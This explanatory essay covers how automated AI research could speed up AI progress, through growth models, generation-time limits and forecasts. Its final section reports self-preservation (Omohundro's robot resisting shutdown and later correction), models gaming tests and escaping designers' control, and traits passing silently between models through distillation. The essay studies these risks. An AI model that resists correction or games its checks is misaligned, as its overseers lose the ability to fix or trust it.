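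AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large jump in how many researchers can work together, but the number would still be limited. Salvaggio's worry about copies that think alike also applies here. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train the AIs on a team to differ more in how they think than people do.

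Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion. But he argues that nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so forecasts of the timing are unreliable. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to find out at what group size extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that size.

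### Spurts and narrow gains

Bottlenecks could also produce something between an explosion and a fizzle. Cunningham and colleagues model two such outcomes. One is a growth spurt, which can end while AI could still improve the parts it is good at, because the other parts hold back overall progress.

Suppose a training process has two stages that each need 50 chips, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that stage's efficiency cuts the total from 100 chips to 75. The next doubling cuts it to 62.5, and the third to about 56. After ten doublings the stage is about a thousand times as efficient, but the process still needs slightly more than 50 chips. Anyone who measured only the early gains might expect them to continue. Measuring only the late ones might lead someone to conclude that AI had stopped being useful, even though progress could start again if AI learned to improve the other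 stage.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as the code that runs a model. They expect it to help less with new network designs, which take a lot of resources to test. That would be a serious limitation if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from a new network design.

The other outcome is a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at AI research but not at everything else. Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts to grow twice as fast, but each gain adds only half as much as before to AI's skill at medicine because there isn't enough medical data. AI's progress in medicine would then continue at the old pace while its progress in AI research accelerated.

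Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in fields where a computer can check the results, such as software, games and mathematics. It might lead to solutions to old mathematical puzzles and, through computational chemistry, to new materials, while messier fields move slowly. But it might not stay narrow, because a system aimed only at improving benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

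### Chips and money

The chip-design and production loops could ease the shortages of compute for training and experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the usual growth model to include these loops. In the extended model, research in one sector helps research in others, so better software helps people design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. AI also raises the economy's output, and people invest some of the extra income in more chips and research.

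Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A loop that would die out without the others can therefore contribute to an explosion. In one simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years.

The requirements for explosive growth seem surprisingly low. In their summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks equally across the whole economy is enough, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating chip research helps much more than automating the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished more slowly for chips than in other sectors.

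These figures depend on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge is generous. They treat tasks as having a σ of 1, so plentiful AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. If tasks are complements instead, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the growth fades. There is some historical reason to worry about this. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work that people did in 1800, and growth didn't explode, although the change took two centuries and machines did very little research until recently. Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome these bottlenecks, but they don't claim that automation will be that fast. They also note that an explosion could take many decades if the loops were only just above the threshold.

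The loops that are most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because a company can expand chip production by building more of the same factories, whereas software progress depends on new discoveries.

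Spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever. Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

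## How fast could it go, and what would end it?

The 17-month calculation ended with infinite progress before the end of month 19, which nobody expects to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that such infinities depend on the exact form of the equation and on the assumption that AI improves continuously instead of one generation at a time. Without those assumptions, progress could keep getting faster without ever becoming infinite.

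### Why the usual equation runs to infinity

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Jones's equation simplifies to:

$$\dot{A} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

(Ord writes the exponent $p$ as $r$, but it isn't the returns to research effort.) If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $p$ is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The 17-month calculation had a $p$ of 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. Even with a $p$ of 1.01, they would all fit into about 54 years. Under this equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time.

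Ord points out that a power of $A$ is a convenient choice but a very specific one. He tries another:

$$\dot{A} = kA\log A$$

If $A$ starts at 2 and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the next three take 2.6, 1.9 and 1.4 months, so growth is still faster than exponential. But the doubling times now shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings can't happen in a finite time.

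| Doublings completed | Months needed if $\dot{A} = kA^{1.39}$ | Months needed if $\dot{A} = kA\log A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| 15 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| 63 | 19.0 | 27.0 |
| 1,023 | 19.0 | 45.0 |
| infinitely many | 19.0 | never |

The last column is a double exponential, in which $A$ is 2 raised to a power that doubles every 4.5 months. Both equations take about a year and a half to produce 15 doublings, a gain of nearly 33,000-fold. The difference between them would matter little to a laboratory going through such rapid growth.

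To find out whether any growth law is singular, Ord adds up the time that all the gains would take. If $f(A)$ is the speed of improvement at level $A$, the next small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and the total is:

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If $A$ grows at a rate $f(A)$, the time it takes to reach a given level is the integral of $1/f(A)$ up to that level. Growth is singular, meaning $A$ becomes infinite in finite time, if this total stays finite as $A$ increases without limit. It does for $f(A) = A^{p}$ with $p$ above 1. For $f(A) = A\log A$, the total is $\log(\log A)$, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so growth is not singular.

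The $A\log A$ law could apply if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one gets slightly more productive as the population grows, because they pick up ideas from each other. Ord admits that this case is narrow and that a little duplicated work could spoil it.

The test is hard to apply when monitoring a laboratory, because it depends on $f(A)$ at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only a small range. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the monthly gain passes 100% within a year, yet capability never goes to infinity. Ord still counts rising growth rates as some evidence of an explosion, but they can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation.

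Some measures can also reach infinity after only a modest improvement. If a system fails once in 100 hours, then once in 1,000 hours, then never, its average time between failures has become infinite, but its reliability has only gone from very good to perfect. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is rather like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

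### Generation time

More importantly, Ord argues that each round of feedback takes time. Someone has to build the better AI before it can help build the next one, so capability rises in steps.

Suppose each generation's capability equals the previous generation's capability plus its square, and each generation takes six months. Starting from 2, capability grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two years, but it remains finite in every generation. The continuous version of the same rule ($\dot{A} = A^2$, with time measured in generations) reaches infinity after three months, before the first new system would be finished.

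Growth can never be singular if generations have a fixed length, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires generation times to fall towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The improvements must also add up to infinity, but each can be smaller than the last. Ord proves that both conditions are necessary and that exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no singularity, no matter how large the improvements are.

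Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Chips were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI researchers running on those chips took over the work, their first doubling would take two years. They would then run twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinite speed after four years. (This ignores the growing difficulty of the research and the time needed to build a chip factory.)

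Suppose a laboratory's first generation lasts six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into $6/(1-0.8) = 30$ months. But suppose no generation can take less than a month.

| Generation | Length with no floor (months) | Total with no floor | Length with a one-month floor | Total with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
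| 2 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 17.7 | 3.1 | 17.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 25.0 | 1.3 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 26.8 | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 37.0 |

Generations practically stop getting shorter after the eighth, about 25 months in. From then on, the laboratory produces one generation a month. If each generation doubles capability, AI improves fourfold a year at the starting pace and 4,096-fold a year at the floor. A floor therefore rules out singular growth but still allows an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress in months.

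The floor depends on the loop. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and better scaffolds take seconds. He thinks the very short loops would quickly run out of improvements, because they change such a small part of what makes an AI good at research. That fits the scaffold-editing programs, whose gains mostly came early. Since long training runs are the obvious candidate for the floor at a frontier laboratory, Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

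Real generations are less tidy than this, because some improvements don't have to wait for a new training run. That makes generation time hard to express as a single figure, but the argument against a singularity still holds, because every improvement takes some time. Ord also says the process isn't necessarily safe just because singular growth is unlikely. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

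### Where the progress would stop

Progress must also eventually hit a ceiling, and Ord lists several that an intelligence explosion could hit well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be a poor use of that chip. Training data lacks a lot of information because people never write it down. The explosion could even stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

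Two intelligence explosions could end at different levels of capability, and the AI that either one produces might be far from omniscient. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game from a bad enough position.

Ord combines the floor on generation length with the ceiling on improvement to sketch an explosion that looks quite plausible. Progress starts exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as room for improvement runs out.

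In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how much the software loop could speed up AI progress. Their model starts when AI can do all of the research. Its three main inputs are how much faster software progress becomes at that moment, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave each input a range of values and ran the model many times with values drawn at random. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

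These are years of total progress at the recent rate, which came from more chips as well as better software, but the loop has to achieve them with software alone. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, three years of progress requires software about 1,700 times as efficient, and ten years requires software about 60 billion times as efficient. The amount software can still improve when AI takes over the research therefore limits the size of the explosion, however strong the feedback is. A millionfold improvement would deliver about five and a half years of progress, and a trillionfold improvement about eleven.

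Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Davidson told a reader on LessWrong that he asked people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and had them guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the results. He agrees that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It should also make small ones more likely, unless all the extra uncertainty is on the high side. One reason to take the low side seriously is that Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains needed ever larger training runs, and the software loop gets no new chips.

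### Sudden or gradual

AI researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "take-off", and they have argued for years about whether it would be sudden. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate explosively. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a more gradual take-off in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*.

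Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it and people will use it, so the world will already be changing quickly when the extremely good one arrives. He called this a slow take-off, though it is slow only compared with a more sudden one. He predicted that world output would double within a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year.

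Much of the argument was about Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which he took as evidence that a small change in the brain can suddenly make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so when that ability appeared, easy improvements to it were still available. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make useful systems. This is a good answer as long as developers are selecting for the right thing. If they spent years training for benchmark scores and then discovered how to train for good research judgement, the jump in ability could be large.

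Yudkowsky and Christiano also made predictions that other people could check. When they debated the subject in 2021, Yudkowsky expected AI to have fairly little effect on the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, partly because regulation would keep it out of many industries. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. An OpenAI model reached that standard in 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was about twice Christiano's, the result should shift the odds toward his view by only a factor of about two.

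Recent progress looks more gradual than sudden. AI's share of Anthropic's work grew over many months, and METR estimates that the company's pace has only doubled. The one visible jump came with reasoning models. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off gain in performance and a faster trend, although several other curves also fit each measure well. A single new method can evidently shift the whole field, as Yudkowsky would expect, but progress then continued at a rate that people could measure and plan around.

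None of this settles the main disagreement about what happens once AI does the research better than people do. Christiano's economic test is also unresolved, since world output isn't growing at anything like 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. If AI takes over AI research in the next couple of years, there won't be time for a four-year doubling beforehand. He could still be right about output, because factories and power stations take years to build however clever the AI is. But governments wouldn't get the long economic warning that his prediction seems to imply.

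A gradual take-off inside a laboratory could also look sudden from outside. Field and colleagues asked the 25 researchers they interviewed whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for keeping them were that a release would help competitors and that research would be a better use of scarce chips. Others thought companies would have to release the models because they need revenue to satisfy investors.

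### When forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when AI will take over programming. Its members published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed the median forecast its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median if a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as these do.

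The figures below come from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), except Kokotajlo's, which come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, while Kokotajlo forecast an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

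| Forecast made | Forecaster and method | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, from METR's time horizons | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, from research benchmarks | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, revised time-horizon model | 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| Before the 2026 update | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | – |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | – |

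The largest revision came in December 2025, when a new model moved the group's median for full automation of coding three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change more to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence. Since the date can move by several years mostly because the model changed, it isn't worth quoting without its range. The group's next update, for the second quarter of 2026, moved its dates slightly earlier again, and AI Futures Project says it has become somewhat more confident because both its model and its evidence have improved.

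An automated coder wouldn't be enough to start an intelligence explosion, since the company might still depend on people to choose experiments. This milestone is close to Cotra's idea of parity, but covers only programming.

Anthropic has more boldly predicted that "powerful AI" will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* interprets this as AI that could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, so to meet the prediction, the company would need to go from AI assistance to full automation within months.

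Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen, however, doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven brought up limits on compute, and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles.

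Each side has an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. One academic said that raising the subject in a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth in capabilities, which needn't be any faster than today's progress, so someone could accept that definition and still expect nothing dramatic.

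METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, with a much more precise question. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. At twelvefold a year, six years of growth comes to about three-millionfold.

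| Assumption | Median of the experts | Median of the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters would disappear, mainly because the superforecasters would change their minds. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, neither group would change its views much, since many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts thought the pace of progress would more likely than not triple if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

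Those forecasts may have been too low. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and METR now estimates that Anthropic's pace has risen a further 1.9-fold since October 2025, or 1.4-fold with every developer's models included. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 2.7 to 3.6 times the pace of the early 2020s. The comparison is rough, because the index doesn't measure effective compute and METR's estimate could be badly off. The pace would also have to last, and the final two-year period that counts starts at the beginning of 2027.

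METR treats the results as no more than suggestive, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But the experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences than about the speed. Both groups also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but most of the gap remained. The experts tended to think that such a pace would mean AI could do almost anything people can, while many superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would still keep the world recognisable.

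## Would each new system keep the aims its builders intended?

Human intervention can restrain an intelligence explosion only if AI systems do what people want, or if people notice when they don't and can correct the systems. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its builders intend. A laboratory might align its present model well and still lose that alignment a few generations later, once models do most of the work of making their successors.

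### Why a system might protect its goals

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system would try to keep its goals the same while improving almost everything else about itself. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess-playing robot as an example. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win at chess, and it expects to win 1,000 more games with its present code. One rewrite would double its speed and bring 2,000 wins. Another would triple its speed but change its goal to winning at draughts, so it would win 3,000 games of draughts and none of chess. The robot would judge both rewrites by its current goal, giving the first a score of 2,000 and the second a score of zero.

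A rewrite affects everything the robot does afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, and to write out their goals if their builders left them implicit in the code.

"The Basic AI Drives" describes three situations in which a system might change its own goals. Somebody could build a system whose goal is to have a different goal. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. And a system facing a rival might give itself a real desire for revenge, then show the rival its code as a deterrent. The last seems the most likely to matter, since competing AI systems might be able to inspect each other.

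The argument also assumes that a system judges its future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that a highly intelligent system would swap its goals for easier ones and so escape its designers' control. For instance, if the chess robot's goal is to raise its internal count of wins, it can stop playing and edit the count. Omohundro's answer is to define the goal as winning actual games. That is much harder with a trained network, because developers can reward only what they can measure. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to pass them even when the software does not work.

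A system also has just as much reason to preserve bad goals as good ones. Omohundro's robot resists being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. If its builders forgot to tell it not to hurt anyone, it has the same reason to stop them from adding that rule later. So goal preservation helps only if the builders got the first goals right, and otherwise it makes their mistake harder to fix.

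Builders would like a system that keeps its aims but lets people correct them, a property called corrigibility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats corrigibility as a question of whether the AI trusts people enough not to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to modify it.

A system that tries to preserve its goals may fail. A modern model's aims, if it has any, are encoded in billions of weights that nobody fully understands. A model that tried to pass its aims on to a successor would face the same alignment problem as its developers.

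### The Löbian obstacle

The most reliable way to preserve a goal would be to prove that the successor will pursue it. The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, depends on such proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. A system that reasons by proof can't, in general, trust a successor that uses the same methods of proof.

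The difficulty starts with the successor being cleverer. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. My successor will act only after proving that the action is safe.
2. Whatever my successor proves is true.
3. So whatever my successor does will be safe.

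If a system and its successor use the same axioms and rules, proving that whatever the successor proves is true amounts to the system proving the same about itself. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system cannot do this, because it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can also prove S.

To see why, let S be "this rewrite is safe", and suppose the system trusts its own proofs about S. Now let L be the self-referential sentence "If I can prove L, then S is true."

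1. If the system had a proof of L, it could confirm that L is provable. Combining this with L itself would give it a proof of S.
2. The system can follow that reasoning, so it proves "if I can prove L, I can prove S".
3. It trusts its proofs about S, so it also proves "if I can prove L, then S is true".
4. But that sentence is L, so it has now proved L.
5. With a proof of L, it can prove S.

The system has "proved" the rewrite safe without looking at it. It could prove the rewrite unsafe in the same way, so a system that trusted all its own proofs would contradict itself, and its proofs would be worthless.

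One way around this is for the system to trust only a successor with weaker methods of proof. A system can have an extra axiom stating that a certain weaker system is reliable. But the successor then needs an even weaker successor, and so on, even though the process is supposed to make each system better than the last. If the first system starts with fifty such axioms and each handover uses one up, the fifty-first handover can't go ahead.

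Logicians have tried to get around the obstacle while still relying on proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, used in most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers a solution based on a weaker notion than truth, and also suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Omohundro would doubt that this limit could hold, because he argues that a capable system would look for a way around it, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the forbidden computation.

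Others have given up on certainty. *Understanding Trust* credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. This reasoner trusts its later beliefs. Roughly speaking, on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95%, even if it now thinks the statement unlikely.

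The reasoner can also make sensible exceptions for paradoxes, distrusting its future self about them while still trusting it about everything else. One example is the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future self gives it exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and the present reasoner, when told this, gives it a very low probability.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a reasoner that weighs arguments and can change its mind. Such a reasoner could plausibly start to believe a claim after learning that a good argument for it exists, without seeing the argument, and nothing like Löb's theorem seems to rule this out.

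These results concern a reasoner's trust in arguments or in its own later beliefs. Trusting a successor's decisions requires more, because an agent can have a good reason to change how it decides even if its goals stay the same. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a being that can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the most popular theories of rational choice you should refuse. An agent that follows one of those theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay.

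Demski and colleagues study agents that always do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, so they would pay the $10 anyway. They prove that, under strong assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the most realistic version, a modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications, and the agent can't be penalized for how it thinks. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be before it knows what that action is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call even the improved results they hope for "woefully unrealistic".

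Trained networks don't base their behaviour on formal proofs, and MIRI had already thought it unlikely that real agents would do so entirely. So Löb's theorem doesn't prevent one language model from trusting another. But the theorems about trust don't apply to language models either, so they give no assurance that a successor will keep its predecessor's aims.

Proofs could still help with part of the problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring systems that modify themselves to attach a proof to each modification, now that language models and better verification tools make proofs easier to produce. If a fixed program checks the proofs, the system doesn't have to vouch for its own reasoning. This could work well for a property such as "never writes to files outside this folder", but nobody knows how to write "still wants what its builders wanted" as a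 formula about a network's weights.

### Small errors over many generations

Without proof that each new system will keep the intended aims, every handover from one system to the next has some chance of losing them. If each handover preserves the aims with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that they survive fifty handovers is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61.

| Chance of preserving the aims at each handover | After 10 handovers | After 50 | After 100 |
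|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost nil |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The figure of fifty handovers is an illustration, not a forecast. A short explosion might need only ten, and a laboratory that makes a new model every six months would take 25 years to reach fifty. But in the earlier example, where the time per generation shrank from six months to one month, the fiftieth would arrive in about five and a half years.

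The calculation is too pessimistic if people can repair the damage. Suppose each handover still has a 1% chance of spoiling the aims, but the laboratory has a 20% chance of noticing and fixing spoiled aims at the next handover. The chance that the aims are intact then settles at 20/21, or about 95%, however many generations there are. If the chance of repair is only 5%, the chance that the aims are intact after fifty handovers is 84%. So a moderately good chance of catching errors later can help as much as making each handover ten times as reliable.

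Srikanth and colleagues found that rewriting an agent can also make it less likely to game its measure of success.

Independence is also doubtful, because a laboratory will probably use similar training methods and tests for each generation. Suppose the methods have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that spoils the aims at the first handover, and that otherwise every handover goes well. Each generation then has a 99% chance of having the right aims, and so does the whole series of fifty, compared with 61% if the risks were independent. But if the flaw exists, every generation has it and passes the same faulty tests, so a long record of good results would be weak evidence that the aims are right. The first system's aims could also be flawed, and perfect copying would then pass the flaw to every later generation.

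The risk could also rise as the systems get harder to understand. If it starts at 0.1% per handover and grows by a tenth each time, the chance that the aims survive fifty handovers is about 30%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one, which is called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors found that the new model (the "student") can pick up traits of the older one (the "teacher") from data that appears to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment goes like this:

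1. Researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They remove the instruction about cats, along with any recognisable hint of it.
4. They train the student on the numbers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that student models sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Computer code and written-out reasoning can carry traits, as numbers can.

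*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers can push a model towards a topic by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Instructing the teacher model to love cats has much the same effect, and it slightly shifts the model's choices even when it is continuing a list of numbers. The student model learns to imitate those choices, most easily by acquiring a similar vector, which also affects what it says about animals. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a related account, in which each training example moves the student very slightly towards the trait and the movements add up.

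It is less clear when this happens. *Steering Vector Distillation* reports that subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank training (usually LoRA), which saves computation by adjusting a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. If that were generally true, a laboratory could avoid the problem by training all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found that subliminal learning doesn't need low-rank training, and that the two models don't need the same starting weights, training texts, size or design.

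Differences between the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. The October study used base models, which have had no post-training. In one set-up, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words, which contain far more information than the words the teacher picks.

A successor is often bigger than its predecessor and has a different design, so it matters a lot whether traits can cross between different models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) says that subliminal learning doesn't occur if teacher and student come from different original models. *Trait-Direction Drift* found that it does, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits crossed between different models when the teacher answered a broad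 range of questions. A laboratory using an old model to write training data for a new one would probably ask it a similarly broad range, so it shouldn't rely on the difference between the models to stop traits from crossing.

The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a preference for one of 30 colours and found that their students picked up preferences for similar colours as well as for the teacher's own. A slightly different favourite colour is harmless, but a similar shift in a model's idea of honesty might not be, especially if it happened again in the next generation.

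Filtering the data may not be enough to stop a teacher model from passing its traits to a student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that traits pass to the student even when someone faithfully paraphrases the teacher's text, and even when the text contradicts the trait. A person checking the data for suspicious content would find nothing wrong.

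This makes it plausible that a successor would inherit traits nobody meant to pass on, though much of the evidence concerns favourite animals and colours. *Reviewing Model Collapse* notes that studies have tested one round of distillation, so it isn't known whether a trait would last through several. It also notes that inherited traits can be good or bad. The same mechanism might help a well-aligned model pass on its good behaviour.

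### What happens as people do less of the research

Somebody has to notice an error before it can be fixed, and researchers now find many by accident while writing training code, reading results and fixing failures. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of this work, they could lose both the chances to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. A researcher who hasn't debugged a training run for two years may not notice that an AI's explanation of a strange result makes no sense.

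The amount of work to check would also grow. Say a team can properly review 200 changes to its code each day. If its agents make 400 changes a day, the team reviews half of them. If the agents make 20,000, it reviews 1%, and a harmful change has a 99% chance of going unreviewed unless the team can guess where to look.

Shorter generations would make this worse. If a thorough safety test takes six weeks, a laboratory that makes a new model every six months has time to finish it, but one that makes a new model every month would have the next model ready before it had finished testing the current one. It would then have to wait, test less thoroughly or hand over the testing to AI, and its competitors or its government would influence which it chose.

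*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that bigger jumps in capability between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. People often discover a model's flaws only after using it for a while. If its successor is far more capable, what they learned may come too late or no longer apply.

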